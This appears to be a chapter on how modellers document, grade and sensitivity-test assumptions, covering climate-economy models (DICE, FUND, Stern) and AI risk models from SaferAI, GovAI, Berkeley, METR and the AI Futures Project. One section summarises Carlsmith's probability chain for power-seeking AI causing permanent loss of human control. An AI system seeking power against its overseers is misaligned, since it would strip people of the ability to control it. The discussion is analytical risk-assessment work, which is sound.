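The modellers' main response was a shared wiki, run by the IAMC, where teams describe their models. By February 2021 it held full documentation for 15 models, according to Skea and colleagues. This documentation covers each model's methods, economic structure, sectors and emissions, and the policies it can test. The remaining teams had filled in reference cards, which list only the main features. A card might show that a model covers electricity, but not what the team assumes a solar panel will cost in 2040.

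The IPCC's earlier scenario databases held little information about inputs beyond population and economic activity. For its sixth assessment, the IPCC also asked teams for the capital and operating costs of individual technologies, and the demand for services such as floor space and passenger travel. These figures are specific to the runs the IPCC cites, so they address Robertson's objection better than a general description of the model does. Teams might not supply everything requested, though, and Skea and colleagues proposed judging the effort partly by how many teams supplied full sets of inputs and outputs.

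The lists of inputs were still patchy in 2021, and their length was only part of the reason. Skea and colleagues explained that journals want new findings rather than small additions to a method, and that funders pay for projects rather than upkeep. These reasons are believable and don't involve bad faith, but they suggest that the gaps will persist unless someone pays to fill them.

A complete list of a model's assumptions could still hide the value judgements among them. Suppose a model must keep the century's total emissions under a cap and can do so by removing carbon dioxide from the air later. If removing a tonne costs $300 in 65 years, that is about $83 in today's money at a 2% discount rate and about $13 at 5%. At 5% the model will tend to put off emission cuts and rely on removal. A reader could study every technology cost in the list and miss that one line, the discount rate, had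 moved the burden onto people born later. In 2021 John Bistline and colleagues called for "deep transparency", meaning that modellers should state their structural assumptions and point out which ones involve values. This takes less work than a full list and is more useful to a minister.

### Grading a number

A number can be well documented and still be a guess. To make this visible, the philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed a notation in 1990 called NUSAP, after its five parts: numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The first three are familiar from scientific measurement. The assessment is a judgement of how reliable the number is, and the pedigree is a set of scores, usually from 0 to 4, that rate how it was produced.

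One of these scores rates the evidence behind the number: 4 for a large set of direct measurements, 2 for figures derived from models or indirect data, 1 for an educated guess, and 0 for speculation. Others rate how closely the quantity measured matches the quantity of interest, how sound the method is, and whether anyone has checked the result against independent data.

Evidence scores show how well supported each part of an estimate is, which the total alone does not. For example, DICE estimates that 3°C of warming costs 3.1% of world output. The parts of that figure that come from published studies would score about 2 for evidence, while the half a percentage point that Barrage and Nordhaus added by judgement would score 1.

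Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues later combined pedigree scores with a measure of how much each input affects the result, and applied the method to a Dutch energy model. The most worrying inputs are those with a weak pedigree and a large effect. The scores are judgements, so two graders may disagree. Averaging an input's scores across criteria is a mistake, because an input with a 4 for method and a 0 for validation would get the same average as one with two 2s, even though nobody has checked the first input.

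Andrea Saltelli, a statistician, and colleagues went further in 2013 with a checklist they called sensitivity auditing. Ordinary sensitivity analysis measures how much a result changes when its inputs change. An auditor also asks who commissioned the model, which assumptions its builders never mention, whether they answered the right question, and whether anyone has exaggerated or played down the uncertainty to suit a purpose. The last check would apply both to a $21 carbon price quoted without a range and to the White House memo that cited uncertainty as a reason to hardly use a carbon price. Unlike a pedigree score, an audit can't be reduced to a number, and its quality depends heavily on how independent the auditor is.

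### SaferAI's six steps

Modellers of catastrophic AI risk have to get most of their inputs from experts, whereas climate modellers can draw on data such as prices and temperatures. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) acknowledges that early models must rely heavily on experts, because AI may create kinds of harm that have no precedent. The most detailed attempt at such modelling so far comes from SaferAI, a non-profit where most of Murray's co-authors work. Murray and colleagues divide the work into six steps, and their nine models of cyberattacks show how much judgement goes into each step.

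The team first chooses scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack, such as a criminal group extorting money from a small company. There are far too many combinations to model, so the team keeps those that were common in the past, are realistic and are likely to change with AI. It then breaks each scenario into the four factors that the model multiplies, including the number of attackers and the damage from each successful attack.

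The team then estimated a baseline, which is the risk if attackers get no useful help from AI. They used threat reports and past cases, most of them two or three years old, and one specialist reviewed each model. Success rates are especially hard to find because attackers don't publish their failures and victims often keep quiet. The team also concedes that showing a reviewer a finished model may bias the reviewer's estimates towards it.

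The fourth step is to choose indicators of what AI can do. Murray and colleagues considered about two dozen benchmarks and kept two, each with 40 hacking tasks. Neither measures how well AI can deceive people, though some of the scenarios depend on deception. In the fifth step, experts estimate how each factor would change if AI could solve a benchmark task of a given difficulty. Finally, the team uses Monte Carlo simulation to combine these estimates into a range for yearly damage.

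The fifth step takes the most work. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For every estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay in that range. They also wrote their reasons, discussed them in an online workshop and answered again. One ransomware model alone required 50 sets of estimates from each expert, and the process took weeks or months.

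The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because probabilities can't exceed 100% and quantities have no upper limit. Their disagreement over quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as one would hope. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another. To its credit, the team reports that one expert estimated a factor at a third of its baseline value, apparently without having looked at the baseline, and that another gave the same answer for every task.

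For the other eight models, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts, and one human specialist checked the answers for implausible values. On the ransomware model, where a comparison was possible, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. When the factors were multiplied together, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times as large as the simulated one. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more closely than the human experts did, as might be expected when one system plays all five.

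In two of the nine models, the AI systems of late 2025 appeared to reduce the damage from attacks. This was partly because Claude expected clumsy tools to get in skilled attackers' way, and partly because of how it stated its uncertainty. The team noticed that Claude often narrowed lopsided ranges, which can greatly lower the average. For example, if an attack usually costs $1 million but has a one in ten chance of costing $100 million, the average is about $11 million. Replacing this with a narrow range around $2 million doubles the typical loss but cuts the average by more than four-fifths. Anyone who saw only the final chart could have mistaken this artefact of the method for evidence that AI reduces damage.

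Murray and colleagues published one complete baseline model as an example, along with its AI-adjusted values, descriptions of the imaginary experts and a summary of the reasons given, so readers can follow one of the nine models from start to finish. They promised to release the code and prompts separately.

### What assuming independence does

A risk model of this kind multiplies the probabilities of several steps, which gives the right answer only if each probability takes account of the earlier steps. Murray and colleagues warn that people who combine claims about AI safety often assume those claims are independent without good reason. A small example with invented numbers shows the effect this can have.

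Suppose an attack has three steps. Half of all attackers are skilled and pass each step 90% of the time. The other half are unskilled and pass each step 10% of the time. An expert who considers any one step in isolation will correctly say that 50% of attackers would pass it.

| Step | Chance for a random attacker | Chance for an attacker who has passed every earlier step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
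| 2 | 50% | 82% |
| 3 | 50% | 89% |
| Product | 12.5% | 36.5% |

The true figure is 36.5%. Passing step 1 is evidence of skill, so 90% of the attackers who reach step 2 are skilled. If there are 1,000 attempts a year and each success costs $100,000, assuming the steps are independent gives yearly damage of $12.5 million instead of the correct $36.5 million. The gap widens with every step added to the chain.

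Assuming independence can also make the estimate too high. If passing the first of three steps tends to set off an alarm, the chance of passing each later step might fall from 50% to 30%, and the true chance of passing all three would be 4.5% rather than 12.5%. A modeller therefore can't correct for the assumption by raising every estimate.

SaferAI's team asked experts to estimate the chance that an attacker passes each step, given success at the previous one. This works if the experts take "success at the previous step" to mean that the attacker has passed every earlier step. An expert who considers only the previous step will miss part of the effect of the earlier ones. Modellers should therefore record the exact wording of the question along with the answer.

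The same problem arises when combining estimates from different experts. Suppose one expert expects 100 attackers who each do $1 million of damage, and another expects 1,000 who each do $10 million. Their totals are $100 million and $10 billion, which average $5.05 billion. Averaging the attackers and the damage separately and then multiplying gives only $3.03 billion, because it also combines each expert's number of attackers with the other's damage estimate. SaferAI's team avoids this by using a single expert's estimates for all the factors in each simulation run.

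### Berkeley's networks

Another way to handle dependence is to include its cause in the model. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams in which each variable is a node and arrows show which variables influence which others. In the example above, the attacker's skill would be a node with an arrow to each of the three steps. When a user enters that an attacker has passed step 1, the network raises the probability that the attacker is skilled from 50% to 90% and updates the probabilities of the other steps accordingly. SaferAI's models are simpler Bayesian networks in which the shared cause is the AI's benchmark score.

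The Berkeley researchers also suggest combining an expert's opinion with later data by treating the opinion as a certain number of past cases. For example, an expert might say that 30% of attacks of a certain type succeed, with confidence equivalent to 10 cases. If 6 of the next 10 real attacks succeed, the estimate becomes 9 out of 20, or 45%. If the modeller had given the opinion the weight of 90 cases, the estimate would have risen only to 33%. Recording the weight is useful because it lets readers see in advance how much evidence it would take to change the estimate.

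Jackson and colleagues mainly offer a method, with phishing as a case study, and do not name a definitive threshold. They recommend using established procedures to collect expert opinion and running several checks, including whether a network correctly predicts new incidents from earlier data. They acknowledge that the data may be too scarce to fill a large network, and that industry reports, a major source of baselines, may overstate some threats to create demand for security products. They also say that society, not statisticians, should decide how much risk is intolerable.

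### GovAI's study of computer worms

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Two worms that damaged data in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, cost roughly $1 billion and $10 billion respectively. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report from the research group GovAI, Halstead and Righetti (2026) asked how much the risk would grow if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to build the rare, powerful tools that such worms need.

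Their model is much smaller than SaferAI's. They divide attackers into five classes, from lone hobbyists to state teams of a thousand. For each class they multiply the chance that it is capable of an attack within a year by the chance that at least one member would be willing. If the result for class i is pᵢ, the chance of at least one attack is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₅)

They multiply this by the damage to get the expected cost of the first major attack.

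This formula assumes that the classes are independent, so it probably overstates the risk, whereas the three-step chain probably understates it. If two classes each have a 20% chance of attacking, the formula gives a 36% chance of at least one attack. If both chances depend on the same stolen tools becoming public, the true figure could be as low as 20%. Something like this happened in 2017, when hackers leaked tools built by America's National Security Agency, and North Korea and Russia both used them within two months.

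Halstead and Righetti made their own estimates and also surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Eight experts and 13 superforecasters answered the first wave in mid-2025. Only four experts answered the second, which ended in January 2026 and supplied these medians for willingness:

| Class of attacker | Halstead and Righetti | Experts | Superforecasters |
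|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Lone professional | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Team of 10 | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| State team of 100 | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| State team of 1,000 | 3% | 35% | 5% |

The third row matters most. If teams of ten had a 50% chance of being capable, the yearly chance of an attack from them would be 2% using the authors' figure and 45% using the superforecasters'. The authors chose 4% mainly because criminal groups that could have launched such worms in the past did not, and because there are far fewer teams than lone hackers. They say they have low confidence in this estimate. They also regret that the question about willingness included the number of attackers in a class, since people may have interpreted it differently.

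Survey participants also estimated total risk directly. With the new AI capability, the median expert put the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 at 41%, and the median superforecaster put it at 15%. Both were at least three times what the same groups expected without it. But the two groups' estimates of total yearly damage without the new capability, $15 billion and $10 billion, were about ten times the historical average. Halstead and Righetti call these baselines implausible and give them less weight. That choice is defensible, and readers can disagree with it because the paper includes the estimates.

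The three groups' broad agreement on the size of the risk, which Halstead and Righetti stress, is weaker support than it seems. They did not ask respondents how much damage a worm would do, and converted the survey answers into dollars using their own range of $1 billion to $150 billion. Some of the experts had also commented on earlier drafts. The GovAI and SaferAI studies are not fully independent either, since Halstead advised on SaferAI's paper and Omer Nevo, one of its co-authors, commented on Halstead's.

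Halstead and Righetti published their spreadsheet and simulation code, and they give a range, a reason and a level of confidence for each class's willingness. This is almost a full record of assumptions, but it lacks a review date. The median expert expected AI to reach the capability in 2031 according to the summary but 2032 according to a later chapter, and the superforecasters' date also differs by a year. Within months of the survey, Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, a model far better at this kind of work than its predecessors. Halstead and Righetti now say the forecasts appear conservative.

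### Carlsmith's chain

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) applies the same arithmetic to the loss of human control over AI by 2070. He wrote it at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Davidson built his takeoff model. His chain has six premises, and he gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans and acts strategically at a high level: 65%.
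- People have strong incentives to build it: 80%.
- It is much harder to build versions that don't seek power in unintended ways than versions that do but still look attractive to use: 40%.
- Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that do great damage: 65%.
- This grows until humanity permanently loses control: 40%.
- That outcome is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Multiplying the probabilities of the premises gives about 5%. Adding ten points to each of the first five and raising the last to 100% would give about 13%, so modest changes to the individual estimates can more than double the result. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

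The numbers came from one person, but Open Philanthropy had about ten reviewers assess the argument and published their comments and probabilities. Their overall probabilities ranged from far below 1% to more than 75%. Twenty-one superforecasters later worked through the same premises, and their estimates came out lower than Carlsmith's. Publishing each reviewer's answer to each premise takes almost no extra work, and it lets readers see whether people disagree about everything or about one premise, which they can't tell from an average.

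Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, has argued that long chains like this push people towards low answers, a mistake he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. When people judge the fifth premise, they find it hard to imagine fully that the first four have come true, so they give a probability too close to the one they would have given at the start. The three-step example shows how large the resulting error can be. A chain can also produce an answer that is too high, if its author gives every step a generous probability in an effort to be charitable. Asking people for the total probability directly, as GovAI did, is an easy check on both errors.

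### How many experts are enough

GovAI's *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* describes a larger survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI reached several hypothetical capabilities. One unusual answer hardly moves the median of 46 experts, but the median of four is the average of the middle two answers, so one person changing their mind can change it a lot.

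Adding more experts doesn't add evidence, however, if they are all guessing from the same few incidents. The experts who take part may also be unrepresentative. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws on 272 experts. The researchers invited 826 people through channels where they could track responses, and 163 (20%) finished the survey. SaferAI's rate was similar, at nine out of 43. People who expect AI to cause great harm may be more willing to spend weeks on such a study, and readers can't tell from the published average whether this happened. GovAI paid about $700 a person, and 21 of the 33 people it invited answered the first wave.

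Researchers who report how many experts they consulted should always report how many they invited, how they found them, what they paid them and which parts of the model the experts saw. SaferAI's nine experts judged only one of the nine models, so describing all nine models as the product of expert elicitation would be misleading.

### Epoch's published reviews

Expert judgement also enters a model when somebody reviews it. Journals normally keep reviews private, so readers learn only that the paper was accepted. Epoch AI published signed reviews of GATE, its model of AI and the economy, and one of them shows how much more readers can learn when reviews are public.

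The reviewer, an economist, called GATE "an impressive achievement" and recommended publication, but doubted several assumptions. The main objection was to the single fixed number that sets how easily one task can replace another. The reviewer argued that AI that helps experienced staff today might supervise or replace them later, and that letting the number change over time could alter the model's main predictions. Benzell also objected to this number on his podcast, but because he thought it should vary between tasks. Since two economists questioned this parameter for different reasons, users have good cause to test it first.

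The reviewer also wanted reasons for the form of some equations, especially the one that makes rapid investment expensive, and a clearer account of the trade-off between training AI and running it. They suggested adding taxes and subsidies, because GATE assumes an all-knowing planner and so can't show what a government might achieve by changing companies' incentives. The reviewer presented these mostly as proposals for later work. Readers of Epoch AI's page can therefore see that a favourable reviewer still had doubts about the model's predictions, which they couldn't have learned from a note saying "peer reviewed".

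Reviewers who sign their reviews may be gentler, and Epoch chose whom to ask. Its form asked for a summary, strengths, weaknesses, improvements, ideas for better graphs and a verdict on publication, but not for views on individual parameter values. The review does not mention the 10% starting share for automation, or the defaults that differ between GATE's text and tables. It suggests smoothing the jagged curves on the website, as long as Epoch discloses it. Asking reviewers to pick the three inputs they trust least, and to give their own values, would make the reviews more like those Open Philanthropy collected on Carlsmith's chain.

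### A record for one parameter

A modeller can follow most of these studies' good practices by filling in a short form for each important input. The example below covers 1/v, the parameter in METR's small takeoff model that sets how much effective compute has to grow before AI can do nearly all AI research. A full set of records for a model this small would fit on a few pages. The entry for contrary evidence is the hardest to write honestly, and someone other than the person who chose the value should draft it. The review date in the example is a suggestion.

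| Entry | 1/v in METR's model |
|---|---|
| Value | No single value; each run of the model draws one at random |
| Range | 1.5 to 4.2. To go from half of research tasks to 99%, effective compute must grow about a thousandfold at the low end and 240-millionfold at the high end |
| Source | The modeller's judgement. METR calls its values "basically educated guesses", which would score 1 out of 4 for evidence |
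| Who chose it | Thomas Kwa of METR, the model's only named author |
| Evidence against it | *For a lower value:* OpenAI's agents went from completing 23% of certain assigned tasks to 46% in seven months, which implies about 1.4, though researchers chose which tasks to hand over. *For a higher value:* in Epoch's test, agents largely failed to invent a good training method, so the last research tasks may be much harder to automate than the first |
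| Date to revisit | 1 March 2027, or earlier if anyone measures the automated share across all research tasks at an AI company |

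## Testing which assumptions drive the result

Filling in a record like that takes time, and a large model has too many parameters to research each one properly. Modellers use sensitivity analysis to decide which ones to focus on, and Quiggin (2006), in *Sensitivity analysis*, lists it among the points on which economists generally agree. However, the most common method can rank the assumptions wrongly.

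### One parameter at a time

The common method is to change one parameter, leave the rest at their best guesses, note the result, put the parameter back and move on to the next. The curve behind *AI 2027* shows what can go wrong. On that curve the time horizon becomes infinite after

t* = T₀/α

which is 45 months when the first doubling (T₀) takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time (α). Doubling T₀ to 9 months adds 45 months, and so does halving α to 5%. Someone who had tried each change separately would expect both together to give 135 months, but they give 180. The extra 45 months is an interaction, an effect that appears only when several parameters change together.

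One-at-a-time tests also try very few of the possible combinations of values. Testing a low and a high value for each of 31 parameters takes 63 runs, including one with every parameter at its best guess, but there are more than 600 trillion combinations of low, middle and high values. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) borrows the analogy of a scaffold made of several ladders, which nobody would test by shaking one ladder at a time. It also cites 2009 guidance from America's Environmental Protection Agency, which asked for methods that measure the effect of one input while all the others vary.

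In 2008, Nordhaus tested eight of DICE's parameters one at a time, moving each by up to six standard deviations from his best guess. One was the price of a "backstop", a technology that could replace all fossil fuels. Moving this price by six standard deviations changed the social cost of carbon by only one cent, from $28.10 to $28.11 per tonne of carbon (about $8 per tonne of carbon dioxide). Anderson, Borgonovo and colleagues (2014), in *Uncertainty in Climate Change Modeling*, varied all eight parameters together. They found that the strongest interaction affecting the social cost of carbon was between productivity growth and the backstop price, even though the backstop price had almost no effect when varied alone.

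The ranking in Nordhaus's test also depended on how far he moved the parameters. Climate sensitivity mattered more than productivity growth at one standard deviation, less at two, and more again at three.

### First-order and total effects

Global sensitivity analysis varies all the parameters at once and then works out how much of the spread in the results comes from each. The standard measures are named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. Let Y be the model's result and Xᵢ one of its parameters. The first-order index is

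Sᵢ = Var[E(Y | Xᵢ)] / Var(Y)

To calculate the numerator, a modeller fixes Xᵢ at one value and averages the result over all the other parameters. The modeller then repeats this for other values of Xᵢ and measures how much the averages vary. The index is the share of the result's variance that would disappear, on average, if the modeller learned only the true value of Xᵢ.

The total-effect index is

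Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | X₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y)

where X₋ᵢ means every parameter except Xᵢ. This time the modeller fixes all the others, lets Xᵢ vary, measures the spread and averages it over many settings of the others. The index is the share of the variance that would remain if someone knew everything except Xᵢ.

A parameter with a high first-order index is a good target for research. A modeller can safely leave a parameter at a best guess if its total index is near zero. Any gap between a parameter's two indices comes from its interactions with other parameters. If a model has no interactions, the first-order indices of independent parameters add up to 100%. Total indices can add up to far more than 100%, because each interaction counts once for every parameter involved in it.

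With a standard sampling method, a model with k parameters needs N × (k + 2) runs, where N is the number of random samples. For METR's eight-parameter model, 1,000 samples would require 10,000 runs. Anderson and colleagues use newer methods that extract the rankings from an ordinary Monte Carlo simulation, so a team that already has one needs no extra runs.

### A parameter that nobody varied

In the *AI 2027* model, T₀ had an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months, but α was 10% in every run. titotal objected that the forecasters had given no reason for this value, even though α was among the model's most influential parameters. The forecasters later gave α a range.

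To see how much this can matter, suppose that α has an 80% range of 5% to 20%. That range is invented. Suppose also that both parameters are independent and lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Since ln t* = ln T₀ − ln α, the variances simply add:

Var(ln t*) = Var(ln T₀) + Var(ln α) = 0.25 + 0.29 = 0.54

| | α fixed at 10% | α free to vary |
|---|---|---|
| 80% range for t* | 25–90 months | 18–122 months |
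| Share of the variance of ln t* from T₀ | 100% | 46% |
| Share from α | 0% | 54% |

Varying α changes the result more than varying T₀ does, but a sensitivity analysis that held α fixed would show no effect from α, however sophisticated the method.

Taking the logarithm hides the interaction because it turns a division into a subtraction. When t* is measured in months, the first-order indices are about 39% for T₀ and 47% for α, and the interaction accounts for about 13%. The total indices, which include the interaction, are about 53% and 61%. A modeller should choose the scale that matters for the decision, which is probably months for someone planning a new law.

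### Rankings for DICE and FUND

*Sobol's Method and the DICE Model* (Reed, 2012) reports an analysis of 31 parameters, using more than 8 million combinations of their values. Reed's team took schedules of emission cuts from DICE and held each one fixed while varying everything else. The table gives the first-order index for the total cost of climate damage and emission cuts, with the total index in brackets. A dash means Reed gives no figure.

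| Parameter | Cuts postponed for a century or more | CO2 limited to twice its pre-industrial level | Warming limited to 2°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent in the damage function | 11% (59%) | 10% (34%) | – |
| Climate sensitivity | 8% (46%) | 13% (38%) | 9% (18%) |
| Savings rate | 6% (38%) | 21% (44%) | 34% (48%) |

The exponent is the 2 in DICE's T². When emissions cuts come late, it accounts for only 11% of the variance alone, but 59% when its interactions with other inputs are included. At 1°C of warming the exponent makes no difference, because 1 to any power is 1. At 6°C, raising it from 2 to 3 multiplies the damage by six. The exponent's effect therefore depends on climate sensitivity and everything else that affects warming.

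Under the 2°C policy, much of the damage never happens, and the price of the backstop technology becomes one of the main drivers of the result. DICE's most important assumptions therefore depend on the policy, and a list of them should say which policy it applies to.

The table omits the discount rate, although varying it changed the social cost of carbon 15-fold in Barrage and Nordhaus's runs. Reed's team discounted costs at the model's return on capital instead of setting the rate through time preference. A higher savings rate increases capital and lowers that return, so some of the effect of discounting probably appears under the savings rate.

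In the journal article that followed, *Identifying parametric controls and dependencies in integrated assessment models* (2014), Butler, Reed and colleagues warn against letting experts shorten the list of parameters before the analysis starts. They found that testing a short list one parameter at a time can misclassify the parameters and so send research money to the wrong places.

Anderson and colleagues tested this by varying all 51 of DICE's inputs by 10% either way. They ranked each input by how much the whole distribution of results shifts once that input is known. For the social cost of carbon, the top three were the elasticity of capital (how strongly output responds to more machines and buildings), the damage exponent and climate sensitivity. None of Nordhaus's eight parameters ranked first for any of the five results they examined, which also included temperature and emissions.

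The equal ranges make this ranking hard to use. For climate sensitivity, 10% either side of 3°C is 2.7–3.3°C, much narrower than the IPCC's likely range of 2.5–4°C. Economists may well know the elasticity of capital to within less than 10%. Anderson and colleagues got consistent rankings with ranges of 5% and 20%, but these also treat every input as equally uncertain. Their ranking shows which inputs most affect the model's output for a given percentage change, and a modeller would still have to combine it with evidence on how uncertain each input is.

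FUND's developers did use different ranges for different parameters. *The Uncertainty about the Social Cost of Carbon* (Anthoff and Tol, 2011) ranked hundreds of parameters by their effect on the social cost of carbon. The most important was how steeply the demand for cooling rises with temperature, ahead of climate sensitivity. The next table shows how some of the ranks change with pure time preference.

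| Parameter | Rank at 0.1% | Rank at 1% | Rank at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steepness of cooling demand | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Climate sensitivity | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Steepness of farm impacts in China | 15 | 3 | 4 |
| Migration from North Africa to the US | 7 | 11 | 542 |
| Benefit of CO2 to crops in Southeast Asia | 579 | 145 | 2 |

People who disagree about the ethical question of how much weight to give future people will also disagree about which facts are worth finding out. A government that gives them nearly full weight would want research on migration, which matters in the long run because the sea keeps rising for centuries. A government that discounts heavily would want research on the benefit to crops, which matters early because it levels off and farming shrinks as a share of the economy.

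Anthoff and Tol's method fits straight lines to the results, and they say it captures only the effects of small changes. Anderson and colleagues add that such methods perform poorly when a model has nonlinear relationships and interactions. A straight line would barely register the effect of a parameter like the ideal farm temperature in FUND. Ackerman and Munitz found that results rose sharply when this parameter was on one side of 1.6°C and fell sharply when it was on the other.

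### The Stern Review

Stern's 2006 review recommended strong early action on climate change. Quiggin wrote the same year that a sensitivity analysis quickly identifies the review's near-zero time preference as the crucial parameter. Stern's team, Nordhaus, Tol and others then exchanged rebuttals in which they tested inputs one at a time. In their 2010 critique, "Sensitivity analysis didn't help", Saltelli and Béatrice D'Hombres concluded, according to Anderson and colleagues, that these tests had failed to support the analysts' conclusions.

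Tests that change one assumption at a time can't establish that a conclusion is robust, as a small calculation with the Ramsey rule shows. Suppose a policy costs $50 today and prevents $1,000 of damage in 100 years. At Stern's discount rate of 1.4%, that benefit is worth $249 today. Replacing Stern's time preference with Nordhaus's 1.5% cuts it to $63, and replacing Stern's η of 1 with Nordhaus's 2 cuts it to $70. Both values exceed $50, so the policy passes each test. With both changes, the benefit is worth only $18 and the policy fails.

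Later work confirmed that discounting deserved the attention it received. Anderson and colleagues found that η was by far the most important input for DICE's measure of welfare across generations. Pure time preference ranked only ninth for the social cost of carbon, but they varied it by just 10% around 1.5%, so none of their runs came near Stern's 0.1%.

### Does attaching probabilities add knowledge?

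Pindyck argues that Monte Carlo simulation can't make a climate-economy model reliable, because modellers don't know the right probability distribution for parameters such as the size of climate damage, and the choice of distribution changes the result. He once compared three plausible distributions for warming, set to have the same mean and variance, and found that they implied very different amounts that people should be willing to pay to avoid the warming.

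Modellers don't know the right equation either. A cubic damage curve that matches DICE at 3°C gives twice DICE's loss at 6°C. He writes that running simulations "won't make up for our lack of understanding".

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks priced bundles of mortgages with a formula that depended on the chance of two borrowers defaulting together. According to Saltelli and colleagues, analysts estimated that chance from a short period of rising house prices, when joint defaults were rare. Running more simulations with the same number would have made the banks more confident without correcting the estimate.

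The usual defence of simulation is that it shows which unknowns matter. Anthoff and Tol used their ranking of FUND's assumptions to identify where more research was needed. Climate sensitivity and farming already had large research programmes, but cooling demand and migration had received much less attention. For energy, they thought a relatively small effort could pull together the existing case studies. This guidance is useful even to readers who doubt FUND's dollar figure.

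But the ranking also depends on the range chosen for each assumption. If α's invented range were 8% to 12.5% instead of 5% to 20%, α's share of the variance of ln t* would fall from 54% to 11%. A modeller who doesn't know α may not know its range either, so Pindyck's objection applies to the reply too.

One way to answer him is to state the ranking as a condition. The top of T₀'s range is 3.6 times the bottom, so in this example α matters more than T₀ whenever the top of α's range is more than 3.6 times the bottom. People can state this condition without knowing α's range, and it gives those who disagree about α something specific to discuss, although it still assumes the equation is correct.

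### Assumptions without a range

A structural assumption has no high or low value, so varying the parameters can't test it. Saltelli and colleagues describe a Dutch study which estimated that overhead power lines cause 0.4 to 0.5 of the roughly 110 cases of childhood leukaemia each year. Researchers later searched the study for assumptions and initially listed 35, many of them unstated. The assumption that power lines cause leukaemia at all came first in the final ranking. The ministry that commissioned the estimate had asked for it on that basis, but if the assumption is false, the correct estimate is zero.

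The AI Futures Project found a similar assumption in its first model for *AI 2027*, which implied that software improvements never get harder to find. Its staff say they hadn't realised this, and they corrected it in the AI Futures Model. With Eli Lifland's median parameters, and doublings that speed up in both versions, the forecast date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031.

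About three of those five years came from changes to the equations. Two came from slower gains from AI's help with research, which included correcting for harder discoveries and fixing a bug, and one came from adding the computing power that experiments need. New parameter estimates and slower projected growth in chips and staff added about a year each. The new model gives only a 9% chance that a superhuman coder arrives before the old model's median date. The forecasters say these improvements changed their views more than new data did.

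The most direct test of a structural assumption is to run the model with a different equation. Modellers can also treat the choice of equation as one more parameter. For example, the time from a 15-minute horizon to a ten-year one is 16.3 × T₀ if every doubling takes equally long, and 8.2 × T₀ if each takes 10% less time than the last. If the two equations are equally likely and T₀ varies over its published range, the choice of equation accounts for 32% of the variance in the logarithm of that time. This lets modellers compare a structural dispute with a disagreement about parameter values. But the method covers only the equations that somebody thought of, and the probability assigned to each is another judgement.

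A backcast can reveal a flawed equation that nobody suspected. When titotal ran the old model back to 2022, for example, the model showed AI slowing research down. Backcasts are less useful for choosing between curves that both fit the past.

### Searching for failure

Robust decision making, a method developed at the RAND Corporation, starts from a policy instead of a forecast. Analysts test the policy under many combinations of assumptions and look for the few conditions that best describe the cases in which it fails. They then change the policy and test it again. The results can be useful even when nobody agrees on how likely the different assumptions are.

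Suppose a government needs 36 months to set up a system for testing AI models and wants it running before t*. The plan fails whenever T₀/α is less than 36 months. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, this happens when α is above 12.5%. With the invented distributions, the plan fails in about 35% of runs, but the 12.5% boundary does not depend on those distributions. Officials could ask forecasters whether α might plausibly exceed 12.5%. They could also ask what it would take to finish in 24 months, since the shorter schedule would raise the boundary to about 19%.

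Reed's team did the first half of this kind of analysis for DICE. They tested emission cuts meant to keep carbon dioxide at twice its pre-industrial level and found that concentrations exceeded the target in 45% of the sampled futures. After a century, the median cost of damage and cuts was 6.8% of consumption, against 3.6% when every parameter had its best-guess value. Only 14% of the futures were cheaper than the best-guess case. *Inaction and climate stabilization uncertainties lead to severe economic risks*, another study of the same target in DICE, traces most of the variation in costs to climate sensitivity, the number of countries taking part and the price of cleaner energy.

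The 45% is not a probability, because Butler and colleagues explicitly make no claim about how likely each combination of parameters is. They also kept the schedule of cuts fixed, whereas a real government could tighten its policy as emissions rose. The figure still shows that the plan has little margin for error.

### What sliders can show

The AI Futures Project has published a basic sensitivity analysis of its model and found that some parameters matter much more than others. The five main sliders on its website control the parameters that most affect the model's predicted dates and takeoff speed. Visitors can also switch off some features of the model or replace the time-horizon curve with a plain exponential one.

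This is a good way to explore a specific disagreement. A reader who thinks one of Lifland's guesses is too high can lower it and see how far the date moves. Moving a second slider shows whether the two assumptions interact. Switching a feature off tests a structural assumption, which is much harder for outsiders to do with most published climate analyses. But five sliders with ten positions each have 100,000 combinations, so a reader who tries a dozen has seen very little of the model's behaviour.

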